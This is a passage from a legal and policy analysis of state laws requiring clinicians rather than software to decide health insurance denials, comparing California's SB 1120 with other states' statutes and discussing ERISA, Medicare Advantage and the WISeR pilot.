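Suppose the patient with the broken hip is 60 and has coverage through a California HMO. (If she were in Medicare Advantage, SB 1120 would not help her. The managed care department's letter covers those plans only where it specifically includes them, and it does not include them for this law.) Her hospital doctor requests 20 days in a skilled nursing facility, explaining that she cannot climb stairs, lives alone on the second floor and needs daily therapy.

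In a compliant process, the HMO's software compares the patient's own records with its clinical criteria. If she meets them, the software approves all 20 days, which the department's reading of the law appears to allow. If she does not, it sends her file to a physician, perhaps with a note that similar patients usually go home after a week. The physician reads the recommendation from the patient's doctor, the surgeon's notes and the therapist's assessment. The physician may agree with the software and approve only 7 days, but must base that decision on their own judgment of this patient.

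The HMO must then tell the hospital within 24 hours and write to the patient within two business days. It must explain the criteria and clinical reasons for the decision, and its written notice to the hospital doctor must give the physician's name and direct telephone number. When the 7 days run out, the HMO cannot end her care until it has notified her treating provider and the provider has agreed to a suitable plan for what comes next. Those duties predate SB 1120, but the patient's doctor can use them to find out whether anyone read the file.

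It would be plainly unlawful for the software to look up the average stay for a broken hip, cut the request to 7 days and send the letter. The software would be modifying the request itself, and it would probably also be breaking the rule against relying solely on a group dataset. The process would still be unlawful if a physician approved the day's list of reductions in one click, because she would not have reviewed the patient's circumstances.

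The case is more difficult if the physician reads an AI-written summary that omits the stairs, thinks about it, and approves 7 days. The HMO could truthfully report that a competent physician made the decision, and the patient could argue that the physician never considered her individual circumstances. To tell which was right, a regulator would probably need a record of what appeared on the physician's screen, which SB 1120 does not expressly require the HMO to keep.

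### Penalties, filings and Medi-Cal

Either regulator may impose an administrative penalty "for each failure" to meet the statute's requirements, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The amended sections set no dollar amount. A willful violation by a health care service plan is also a crime under the Knox-Keene Act, the 1975 law that governs such plans. The managed care department must check compliance during its periodic on-site surveys. SB 1120 does not give patients an express right to sue.

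If regulators counted each unlawful denial as a separate failure, an insurer using a system on the scale of PxDx could face very large penalties. The statute does not specify whether they should count this way or treat one defective system as one failure.

Both departments have used their power to require documents. The managed care department gave plans until March 21, 2025 to explain how they used AI in reviewing medical necessity, identify contractors that used it on their behalf and submit updated policies. The insurance department asked insurers to file current policies by August 1, 2026 and told them to describe their actual procedures rather than "simply re-state" the statute. Those filings are public and could show how insurers interpret the duty to review and consider a case, but written procedures are weaker evidence of what reviewers do, as the Cigna case suggests.

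Many California plans delegate utilization review to medical groups, so insurers also have to control their contractors. Molina Healthcare's *Artificial Intelligence Use Restrictions* (May 2026) reminded providers that they may not use AI in a way that denies, delays, reduces or modifies covered care "without review by a qualified clinician". That wording is looser than SB 1120, which requires the clinician to make the decision, not just review it.

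SB 1120 applies to managed care plans in Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program, only if the state obtains any federal approvals it needs and does not put federal funding at risk. In December 2024, the managed care department reported that the state did not yet have those approvals. It then wrote that Medi-Cal plans "therefore" had to demonstrate compliance until it announced the approvals. The department seems to have left out a "not", since the statute does not require these plans to comply without the approvals.

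## How other states word the requirement for insurers

Twelve other states passed laws in 2025 and 2026 in response to insurers' use of AI. All the laws allow some use of software in coverage decisions, but they differ in how much it may contribute to a denial and in what a human reviewer must do before signing one.

### Rules against relying on software alone

The most lenient wording is the sole-basis rule. Under the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025), an AI-based algorithm "shall not be the sole basis" of a decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer may still rely mostly on AI to refuse care, as long as it has some other ground. LB 77 does not define AI, so it is unclear whether a code-matching program like Cigna's PxDx would count as AI.

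A separate section of LB 77 sets a stricter rule for prior authorization. A physician must make every adverse determination, except that a clinical peer may do so when the requesting provider is not a physician. That section does not cover bills for care patients have already received, the kind PxDx handled. For those bills, LB 77 has only the sole-basis rule.

The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) expressly lets insurers use AI for an "initial review" of a prior authorization request, but not as the sole basis for a decision to "deny, delay, or downgrade" it. Downgrading includes treating an urgent request as a standard one and replacing the requested service with a lower-level one. An insurer that offered the patient with the broken hip a visiting therapist instead of a nursing facility would downgrade her request.

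Iowa's sole-basis rule took effect in July 2026. Starting in January 2027, a stricter rule requires a physician in the same or a similar specialty to make any decision to deny or downgrade a physician's request. The reviewer must sign a statement of the reasons, and the insurer must attest in writing to the reviewer's qualifications. The stricter rule does not mention delays.

Georgia's law, the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026), prohibits software from issuing an adverse determination until a qualified person "conducts a utilization review in which a clinical peer participates". Legislators substituted this requirement for a sole-basis rule in an earlier version, the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444*. The law isn't quite a sole-basis rule, though its title refers to decisions based "solely" on AI and the trade publication Becker's describes it that way in *7 AI health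 insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

"Participates" is a weak verb, and the same law allows software to "participate in decision-making processes". *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes the law as requiring a licensed provider's approval, but the enacted text does not use the word "approval". The main protection for the peer's judgment is a sentence barring software from superseding it. If the peer thinks the patient needs the care, the software cannot refuse it. The law is less clear about a peer who glances at the case and forms no opinion.

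### Whether Texas forbids recommendations

Texas's *S.B. No. 815*, as enacted in 2025, goes further by barring insurers' reviewers from letting an "automated decision system" make an adverse determination, "wholly or partly". It is unclear whether a program has partly made the decision if it recommends a refusal and a physician then adopts that recommendation.

The Texas law's definition of an automated decision system suggests that the ban also covers software that only recommends adverse determinations. The definition includes algorithms that "make, suggest, or recommend" decisions, and legislators had little reason to mention recommendations if they were concerned only with software that decides. They also made an exception for administrative support and fraud detection, which implies that other uses may be unlawful. In *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), the Kansas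 Legislative Research Department reads the law to mean that Texas insurers may use AI only for those two purposes. That reading is too broad in at least one respect, because the ban covers only adverse determinations and doesn't stop insurers from using software to approve care.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* as introduced contained a sole-basis rule. The Legislature's *Committee Substitute for S.B. No. 815* (2025) would have barred insurers from using software "in any way to suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" a refusal. Of these verbs, legislators kept only "make" in the final version. An insurer could argue from this history that legislators considered a ban on recommendations and rejected it.

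That deletion is strong evidence that a recommendation alone is lawful, but the word "partly" must still have some effect. It could plausibly cover a program that decides one part of a case, such as whether a patient meets the criteria for skilled nursing, and leaves the rest to a physician. A cautious insurer would not show its reviewers the software's negative recommendations until a court or the insurance commissioner resolves the question.

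Legislators also dropped two protections from the committee's version. One would have let only a Texas-licensed physician in the same or a similar specialty refuse a physician's request. The other would have required insurers to tell patients whether and how they used AI. SB 815 limits what software may do but does not itself specify who must make the decision.

### Duties on the reviewer

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review the denial" and exercise "independent medical judgment" before the insurer refuses a claim or a prior authorization request on medical grounds. The director may not "rely solely on recommendations from any other source". Earlier drafts focused on AI, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025), but the final text does not mention it. The broader wording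 is better in one respect because it applies equally to a computer's score and a nurse's advice, so an insurer can't avoid the requirement by arguing that its program is not AI.

Arizona already required a licensed medical director to sign prior authorization refusals and explain them in writing, according to *HB 2175*, the Arizona House of Representatives' summary of the bill. The new law sets conditions for the director's review before signing, and applies them to claims for care already received as well. It would clearly forbid signing refusals in batches. One weakness is that the director reviews "the denial" rather than the request, which suggests that the insurer has drafted a refusal before the director sees the case.

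The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (SB 319, 2026) uses Arizona's phrases about independent judgment and other sources, but only for prior authorization. It does not expressly require the person who first refuses a request to have a license. The text refers only to "an individual", although the phrase "medical judgment" implies some clinical training, and Silverboard and colleagues read the law as a rule for health care professionals. The person must know about the patient's condition or consult a specialist who does. If a physician's request leads to an appeal, a licensed physician must review the appeal, or a pharmacist if the dispute is about a drug.

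The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) is closest to California's SB 1120. It allows only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional to deny a prior authorization request as medically unnecessary. That person must do so by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, which is the same language California uses. The Washington bill also states that insurers may use algorithms to "process and approve" requests, whereas SB 1120 leaves open whether they may.

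Washington's conditions on AI largely repeat California's but omit the two broadest, which require insurers to ensure that software never supplants a provider's decision and never "directly or indirectly" causes harm. Omitting them makes compliance more realistic but also removes an argument that a patient's lawyer could have used.

Washington's law has a gap when an insurer approves less care than the doctor requested. The sentence requiring a clinician to decide covers decisions to "deny" care, while a separate sentence bars insurers from using AI as the "sole means" to "deny, delay, or modify" it. An insurer that cut the hip patient's stay from 20 days to 7 could argue that it had modified the request, so an employee without a license could make the decision with AI's help. The patient has a good reply, because elsewhere the law treats approval of a less intensive service as an adverse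 determination that she may appeal.

The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) allows only a physician or other professional "competent to evaluate any recommendation or conclusion of artificial intelligence" to deny, delay or modify a prior authorization request. No other state requires reviewers to be qualified to judge the software's output. Alabama's law does not specify how a reviewer would acquire or prove this skill.

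Alabama needed a new rule more than most states did. Its 1994 law requires either that a physician review a case or that the insurer apply standards a physician approved, according to the *State AI Health Tracker* (2026), a survey of state laws by the law firm Holland & Knight. Software applying such standards could arguably have refused care without a physician reviewing the case.

But a provision near the end of SB 63 weakens the rest of the law by letting an insurer satisfy its main duties, including the duty to have a clinician decide, with an attestation from a company representative who reasonably relied on internal policies and outside vendors. An insurer could argue that the attestation protects it even if no physician saw a particular request. The Department of Insurance could answer that the same law lets it penalize refusals that ignore a patient's history, a power that would mean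 little if an attestation were always enough to protect the insurer.

### A physician signs after 20 seconds

Suppose software recommends refusing the hip patient's stay in a nursing facility. A nurse summarizes the patient's file in a paragraph, and a physician spends 20 seconds reading it before signing the refusal. Whether this is lawful depends on the state.

In Nebraska the denial is probably lawful, because a physician made the decision and could rely on the nurse's summary as well as the software's output. The patient could argue that the nurse merely repeated the software's reasons and the physician added nothing, so that AI was in substance the only basis, but she would have trouble proving it. Nebraska does require a physician to consider the relevant medical records on appeal, but few patients appeal.

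Texas's SB 815 makes a refusal unlawful if an AI recommendation counts as partly making the decision, even if the physician spent an hour on the file. If it does not, the law does not prohibit the physician from reviewing the file in 20 seconds.

Arizona's law is harder to satisfy. The physician would have to be the insurer's medical director. The review would also have to be individual, which this one was, and reflect independent judgment, which is doubtful here. A director who saw only the software's recommendation and a nurse's paragraph endorsing it probably relied solely on recommendations from other people or programs. If the paragraph instead set out the facts neutrally, the insurer could claim that the director weighed them, however briefly.

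The process is most likely to break the law in Washington, where the statute lists what the reviewer must consider. If the nurse's paragraph omitted the hospital doctor's recommendation or the fact that the patient lives alone up a flight of stairs, the physician did not consider it, and the insurer broke the law. The insurer would be in a better position if the paragraph were complete, because the law does not explicitly require the physician to read the original records.

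A 2026 bill in the Louisiana Legislature is stricter. It would require the physician signing a refusal to be someone "who personally reviewed the medical record". However long the physician took, reading only a paragraph written by a nurse would not meet that requirement.

### Time, workload and pay

None of the laws described so far sets a minimum time for a review or limits how many cases a reviewer may handle. They are more likely to push insurers to work quickly. Washington generally gives insurers three calendar days to answer a standard electronic request and one day for an urgent one. Nebraska allows seven days, or 72 hours if the request is urgent, and treats the care as approved if the insurer misses the deadline. These deadlines protect patients from long waits, but an insurer with too few physicians could meet them by having each physician read less of each case.

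Only Nebraska has a rule on pay. It prohibits paying utilization review companies according to their volume of denials, and the companies may not reward or penalize individual reviewers for how many denials they issue or uphold. The rule would not stop a company from paying reviewers by the case, which rewards speed whatever the outcome. It also would not clearly cover a target like the one reported at naviHealth, which concerned the length of patients' stays rather than the number of denials.

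### Reports, audits and penalties

Maryland relies heavily on disclosure to its regulator. HB 820 took effect on October 1, 2025, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Health Insurance* (2025), and applies to insurers, private review companies and pharmacy benefit managers, which administer drug coverage. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) found that it closely mirrors California's SB 1120. But its human-review requirement is less direct. Software may not replace "the role of a health care provider in the determination process", according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, and an older section of the insurance code governs that process.

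A second Maryland law, HB 1563, has required more detailed reports since June 2026. Every quarter, insurers must tell the commissioner how many adverse decisions they made, what types of service were involved and whether they used AI or other software. Silverboard and colleagues call these requirements novel, although the American Medical Association had already listed quarterly reporting of AI use under HB 820. The clearer innovation is a rule, described by Holland & Knight, that an insurer must explain itself if its adverse decisions for a type of service grow by 10% in a year or 25% in three years.

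Tracking each type of service can reveal a large change that an overall figure hides, as UnitedHealthcare's did with its nursing facility refusals. Those refusals were in Medicare Advantage, which is largely outside state control, but tracking by service should flag the same pattern in a plan that Maryland regulates. The commissioner may also investigate a pattern of refusals for emergency care and send the cases to independent reviewers at the insurer's expense.

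Washington insurers must report each year the percentage of their prior authorization denials that AI aided, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). That percentage will be hard to interpret. If software sorts every request before a clinician sees it, an insurer could reasonably report that AI aided all of its denials, even if the clinicians ignored the software. Neither state's reports would show how often reviewers disagree with the AI.

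Nebraska and Utah insurers must disclose their use of AI to regulators, network providers and members, and on their websites. Utah also requires public statistics on refusals and the results of appeals. In Washington, a denial notice must give the credentials and specialty of the provider who had "clinical oversight" of the decision. That provider might be a supervisor rather than the person who reviewed the file, so Iowa's signed statement is better evidence of who made the decision.

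Nebraska and Texas let regulators audit insurers' software at any time, and Washington makes insurers' policies on using AI subject to audit. Alabama instead requires insurers to certify every year that their AI is fairly applied, does not unlawfully discriminate and "does not rely on a group dataset". California's version of the dataset rule is softer because it includes the word "solely", which Alabama left out. Read literally, Alabama's wording would rule out most predictive models, since they learn from groups of past patients. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended that, since they wrote the law for insurers that use AI.

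Alabama's department must notify an insurer, wait up to 30 days for a response and hold a hearing before it can order the insurer to correct its procedures. Only repeat violations can lead to a fine, and the fine is small, capped at $5,000 for a violation frequent enough to indicate a general business practice. Cigna expected to save far more than that by adding a single test to PxDx. The department may also suspend or revoke an insurer's authority to do business, which is a more serious threat than the fine.

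Iowa's insurance commissioner can similarly suspend a company's authority to conduct utilization review after finding a pattern of violations, and can also use the state's ordinary insurance penalties. The Texas and Arizona acts set no penalties of their own.

### Colorado and the downcoding laws

Colorado's HB 26-1139, which takes effect in January 2027, applies to an unusually wide range of organizations. According to Becker's, it covers insurers, pharmacy benefit managers, private review companies, managed care entities and organizations that administer behavioral health services. A qualified professional must review any denial for lack of medical necessity before it is issued. Unlike most of the insurance laws, it also addresses AI therapy, barring insurers from covering psychotherapy that AI delivers.

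Indiana and Illinois passed laws on downcoding, in which an insurer changes a claim to a lower-paying billing code. The patient has already received the care, so the immediate loss falls on the doctor or hospital. A law limited to prior authorization does not cover downcoding.

Under Indiana's HB 1271, in force since July 2026, an insurer may not downcode a claim on grounds of medical necessity based solely on AI unless a person reviews the patient's medical record. This duty is more concrete than the one most states impose on a person who refuses care. The reviewer might not need a license. Silverboard and colleagues refer to a health care professional, but their own firm's tracker describes the reviewer as an employee or contractor of the insurer. Indiana also bars providers from submitting claims through AI unless someone involved in preparing the claim reviews it.

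Illinois's SB 3114 takes effect in January 2028. Becker's reports that it will let software flag claims but require a person to make or review every downcoding decision, using the American Medical Association's coding guidelines. The law will also bar insurers from downcoding on the basis of diagnosis codes alone and from targeting clinicians who treat complex or chronically ill patients. The summaries of the law mention a human reviewer but not a licensed one, possibly because the relevant expertise is in billing.

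### Who may decide and when the rules begin

The laws use similar terms for reviewers with quite different qualifications. In Nebraska, a physician outside the requesting doctor's specialty may refuse a request if that physician has suitable "training, knowledge, or expertise". On appeal, the reviewer must have more closely related experience. Iowa will require even the first reviewer to have a similar specialty and the expertise to treat the condition. Iowa's rule should improve reviews, but it could be expensive for an insurer that needs a reviewer for every rare specialty.

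| State law | Who must decide or take part | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland HB 820 | A health care provider, under an older section of state law | October 2025 |
| Nebraska LB 77 | A physician, or a clinical peer if the requester is not a physician | January 2026 |
| Texas SB 815 | Not specified in SB 815 | Plans issued or renewed from January 2026 |
| Washington SB 5395 | A licensed physician or other licensed health professional | June 2026 |
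| Arizona HB 2175 | The insurer's medical director | July 2026 |
| Indiana HB 1271 (downcoding) | An employee or contractor who reviews the medical record | July 2026 |
| Iowa HF 2635 | A physician in a similar specialty, or a clinical peer if the requester is not a physician | July 2026 for the AI rule; January 2027 for the reviewer rule |
| Alabama SB 63 | A physician or other professional competent to evaluate AI's recommendation | October 2026 |
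| Colorado HB 26-1139 | A qualified professional | January 2027 |
| Georgia SB 444 | A qualified person, with a clinical peer participating | January 2027 |
| Utah SB 319 | Someone who knows the condition or consults a specialist | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3114 (downcoding) | A person applying coding guidelines | January 2028 |

Georgia's SB 444 does not define "clinical peer". A related law, the Georgia General Assembly's *H. B. 197* (2025), lets the treating provider discuss a disputed case with a peer "trained in a related specialty", and the insurer must attempt this discussion before it refuses the care. If the same peer also takes part in the AI-assisted review, the patient's doctor has a chance to correct the software's account of the case.

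### Why counts of these laws differ

Published counts differ even for a single year. Becker's lists seven state laws from 2026. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), published by a company that runs conferences for health insurers, counts the same seven but mentions Indiana's and Maryland's laws separately. Silverboard and colleagues include those two in a list of six and leave out Colorado, Illinois and Iowa. Their article appeared in May, which explains some of the difference. The rest comes from definitions, which are not always applied consistently. For example, Becker's includes Illinois's downcoding law but not Indiana's.

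An older New York law requires a clinical peer to make any adverse determination, and the peer may have to share the treating provider's profession and specialty. The law does not mention AI, but it does not appear to let software refuse care by itself. Holland & Knight identifies similar laws in about 20 states. Some are narrower than the AI statutes. Ohio's peer requirement applies to appeals, and Montana's applies to prescription drugs.

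Illinois is harder to classify. A law in force since January 2025 allows only a clinical peer to make an adverse determination based on medical necessity. KFF notes that it also forbids relying solely on an "algorithmic automated process" for these decisions, while Holland & Knight reports that an "accredited automated process" may approve care. The law therefore regulates automation expressly, and more clearly than some laws that appear on every list of AI statutes.

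Lists of state AI insurance laws can be arbitrary. In 2025, Arizona and North Dakota both passed laws requiring a qualified professional to make any refusal on medical grounds, and neither law mentions AI. The American Medical Association and the Kansas Legislative Research Department count Arizona's law among the year's four AI insurance laws, with those of Maryland, Nebraska and Texas, but leave out North Dakota's. This is probably because Arizona's began as an AI bill.

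Connecticut is probably on some lists by mistake. RISE names it among the states with earlier laws but cites no bill. Neither of the two lists of 2025 laws includes it, and Holland & Knight lists only a bulletin that Connecticut's insurance department issued in February 2024. Some uncertainty remains because California and the four states with 2025 laws make only five, two fewer than MACPAC counted at the end of that year.

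Connecticut's bulletin follows a model that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted in 2023. At least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by April 2026, according to KFF. The model covers every kind of insurance and directs companies to adopt written policies for AI, control its risks and comply with existing law. Connecticut also requires an annual certification. The American Medical Association points out that a bulletin is not enforceable as law, and Connecticut's does not reserve medical refusals for clinicians. It is still useful because it tells insurers what regulators may ask to see, including how a company tested its software and what its vendors' systems do. In a state with an older clinical-peer law, an examiner could use those records to check whether the peer made the decision or only signed it.

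## Which insurance decisions state laws can reach and how federal law limits them

Suppose two neighbors in Spokane, Washington, each break a hip, and their doctors request 20 days in a skilled nursing facility. Both carry cards from the same insurer. The first neighbor works for a bakery that bought a group policy from the insurer. The second works for a manufacturer that pays its employees' medical bills itself and hires the insurer only to process claims. Washington's law requires a licensed professional to make the decision before the insurer refuses the first neighbor's stay, but it does not protect the second neighbor.

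The difference comes from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on employer benefits. ERISA displaces state laws that "relate to" an employee benefit plan, which by itself would remove Washington's protection from both women. But it exempts state laws that regulate insurance, so Washington can still control how the insurer reviews claims under the bakery's policy. ERISA also bars states from treating an employer's own plan as an insurer, so Washington's insurance law does not apply to the manufacturer's self-funded plan, even if the same nurse and the same software handle both requests. The Supreme Court confirmed this reading in *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990).

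The insurer may review both requests the same way because running two systems is expensive. If it does, the second neighbor also gets the review but has no right to it under state law.

The first neighbor will probably lose Washington State's protection when she joins Medicare. If she chooses Medicare Advantage, federal standards override state law except for rules on insurers' licensing and solvency. In traditional Medicare, the federal government pays the bills, and state insurance law does not govern its decisions.

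Medicaid is a partial exception because states run it jointly with the federal government, often through private managed care companies. A legislature can include those companies in its human-review law, or the state's Medicaid agency can write similar duties into their contracts. Some legislatures are more cautious, as California's was when it made SB 1120's application to Medi-Cal depend on federal approval.

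### How many people a state law can protect

Chatlani (2025), in *States try to curtail health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results*, reported that about 90 million people have state-regulated coverage, including Medicaid, and 156 million are in employer plans. She treated all the employer plans as beyond state law, which is wrong for plans that employers buy from insurers. Most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, according to KFF, and employer surveys put the share at around two-thirds. On that basis, about 104 million people are in self-funded plans and 52 million are in plans bought from insurers.

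Chatlani's figure of 90 million people in state-regulated coverage includes roughly 70 million in Medicaid, which leaves about 20 million in other coverage. Medicare covers another 69 million people, about half of them in Medicare Advantage.

| Type of coverage | People (millions, approximate) | Can a state human-review law apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-funded employer plans | 104 | No |
| Employer plans bought from an insurer | 52 | Yes |
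| Marketplace policies and other state-regulated coverage | 20 | Yes |
| Medicaid | 70 | Sometimes |
| Medicare Advantage | 35 | No |
| Traditional Medicare | 34 | No |

These groups add up to 315 million. If every state passed a human-review law that left out Medicaid, the laws would reach 52 + 20 = 72 million people, or 23% of the total. Including everyone in Medicaid would raise that to 142 million, or 45%. The estimate is rough because the figures are mostly from 2025 or earlier and some people have two kinds of coverage. But even a strong state law probably leaves out most of the state's insured people.

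### What federal law requires instead

Medicare Advantage has the most specific federal rules. KFF explains that under a 2023 regulation and 2024 guidance, insurers may not decide medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and a health care professional must review any refusal on medical grounds. Under the guidance, an insurer may use tools like nH Predict to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone.

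These requirements, which took effect in January 2024, resemble SB 1120's, and they have not solved the problem of wrongful refusals. In HHS OIG's study of nursing facility requests from June 2024, insurers still reversed nearly all the refusals that patients appealed. The study does not show what role software played. The Biden administration proposed rules on bias in Medicare Advantage insurers' AI, but the Trump administration did not finalize them.

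Medicaid's managed care regulation requires "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny a service. Although the regulation doesn't mention AI, its wording avoids the gap in California's older statute by requiring a person to make the decision. That person doesn't need a license.

ERISA requires employer plans to give members a "full and fair review" of refused claims. The Labor Department has not explained what that means when a plan uses AI. Its claims regulation requires a plan to consult a suitably trained health professional on appeal if the refusal involved medical judgment. The person deciding the appeal may not defer to the original decision. The regulation does not require this consultation for the first refusal, so the second Spokane neighbor may have to appeal, which few patients do, before she has a clear right to a clinician's involvement.

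ERISA also requires those who run a plan to act in its members' interests. The Labor Department relied on that duty in its case over UMR's bulk denials, but KFF reports that members who sued employers over their health plans have not succeeded so far.

### Medicare's test of AI in prior authorization

In January 2026 the federal government began using AI to review prior authorization requests in traditional Medicare, which had required such authorization for very few services. The pilot program, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Three of these states have passed laws limiting private insurers' use of AI for the same purpose.

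WISeR covers 13 services that officials consider prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections in the spine and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, left out emergency care and other services that patients cannot safely wait for. It assigned a technology company to each state.

Doctors can ask the company for approval in advance, or provide the service and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays, according to *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal decision by GAO, Congress's auditing agency. If the company refuses an advance request, the doctor may resubmit it as often as necessary. No one can formally appeal until Medicare has denied a claim, so the doctor must first perform the procedure and risk not getting paid.

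CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says that a licensed clinician must review every refusal and "confirm" that the request does not meet Medicare's criteria. The word "confirm", like Arizona's phrase "review the denial", suggests that the company decides before the clinician sees the file.

The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse care. CMS starts with the average cost of the service in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has said the share can be as high as 20%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. At that rate, a company could earn up to $1,000 for refusing a $5,000 procedure and would earn nothing for approving it. Nebraska's ban on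 paying review companies by their volume of denials would probably prevent a private insurer from offering such a contract.

CMS argues that the payment rules discourage bad refusals. A company gets only one payment per patient for each service, pays to review every resubmission, and loses its payment if the doctor succeeds on resubmission or appeal. These rules deter bad refusals when a doctor persists, but not when a patient gives up, because the company then keeps the money. CMS also audits the companies' decisions and can reduce their pay for inaccurate or late ones, which could catch some bad refusals that nobody appeals.

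EFF reported widespread delays and denials of care in the program's first months, based on about 1,000 pages of federal records it obtained through a lawsuit. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that CMS wrote to New Jersey's contractor, Genzeon, in February about 459 cases that were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the deadline was three days. Arizona's contractor had sent no decision letters at all, and Ohio's had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. A billing mismatch later led Medicare to refuse payment to Arizona doctors whose requests the contractor had approved, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. CMS also questioned the pattern of denials in Washington, where hospitals surveyed in April said that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took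 four to eight weeks just to get approved.

Much of this was ordinary administrative failure that could have happened without AI, but some of the refusals are harder to explain. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that an Oklahoma radiologist documented four times that his patient had no numbness, and that the reviewer refused the surgery because of numbness. An Arizona doctor who requested an injection in a patient's neck received a refusal about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that AI invented or garbled these details. The head of Oklahoma's contractor said he had not heard of any such errors, and nobody has publicly shown how these arose. But a clinician was supposed to check each refusal against the record, so the reviewers either misread the files or did not look closely enough to catch the software's mistakes.

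GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the notice creating WISeR to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the program. A House committee had approved a bill that included a ban on funding the program, but the bill stalled. Opponents will have another chance to add a ban when the current stopgap spending law expires on December 11, 2026.

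### Regulating the software instead of the plan

In an article due out in 2027, law professor Jennifer Oliva proposes that states reach self-funded plans, without waiting for Congress, by regulating coverage algorithms as products, much as the federal government regulates high-risk medical devices. Her model law would require vendors to prove that their software works before anyone uses it and to monitor it afterward. New state offices staffed by data scientists and health researchers would enforce the law, and patients could sue.

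*An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026), a favorable review of Oliva's article, explains why the article's proposed duties might survive ERISA. They would fall on the software vendor, so the state would not be telling an employer how to run its plan. States already regulate pharmacies and tax insurers that serve self-funded plans, and courts generally accept such laws because they apply to everyone. Oliva argues that the same reasoning applies to software.

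The comparison is imperfect because a pharmacy law applies whether or not an employer's plan is paying, while a coverage algorithm exists to decide claims, which is a central function of a health plan. In *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016), the Supreme Court blocked Vermont from requiring a self-funded plan's administrator to report claims data because it considered reporting central to plan administration. An employer could argue that choosing how to review claims is even more central. Oliva concedes that courts could rule against her. She says the law would still cover every other kind of plan, including Medicare Advantage, but its application to Medicare Advantage is also open to challenge because Medicare law has its own preemption clause.

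Her proposal has a clear advantage over human-review laws because it would test whether the software works well. A clinician who sees one file at a time may never notice that a program underestimates how long patients who live alone need care.

### What the executive order can do

The Trump administration wants fewer state rules on AI. In December 2025 the president signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with federal policy. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "excessive" regulation, but made exceptions for policies such as protecting children.

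An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state statute. Health policy scholar Carmel Shachar pointed out in KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* that the power to displace state law generally comes from Congress, and she thought a challenge to the order would probably succeed. The task force can ask a court to strike down a state law, but must show that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a valid federal statute or regulation. Insurers have to comply with the state law unless a court rules against it.

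The order can still influence legislators. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* warns that states may weaken or drop their insurance rules to avoid a lawsuit. In August 2026, the Justice Department supported the AI company xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. A July proposal from the administration singled out a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination that the state had already repealed, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Neither dispute concerned clinician review of insurance refusals.

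### The bills in Congress

Congress could override state AI laws, which the order cannot do. In 2025 Republicans tried and failed to pass a 10-year ban on state AI regulation. In 2026 the administration followed with a legislative framework that asks Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws. The framework would let states keep enforcing general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, but it would stop them from penalizing AI developers when other people use their models unlawfully.

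Members of Congress have drafted narrower and broader versions:

- In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, reported Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

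Neither had become law by early December.

The insurance laws have a reasonably good chance of surviving a federal ban on state AI laws. A ban that covered only rules on AI development would have little effect on a law about how insurers use software to refuse care. A broader ban might conflict with the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, under which a federal statute generally does not displace state insurance regulation unless it specifically relates to insurance. Congress can avoid that conflict by naming insurance in the bill. Even then, a statute aimed at AI laws might not cover Arizona's HB 2175, which does not mention AI.

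McCarran-Ferguson does not protect state laws on AI therapy, so a state would have to defend them as consumer protection, child safety or ordinary professional licensing. A law that stops anyone without a license from offering therapy is easier to defend on these grounds than one that singles out chatbots. Rules on how a company designs its chatbot would be the most vulnerable to a ban on regulating AI development. If one company builds a therapy service on another's model, the framework's protection for developers might mean the state can penalize only the company that built the service.

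### One national rule or many state rules

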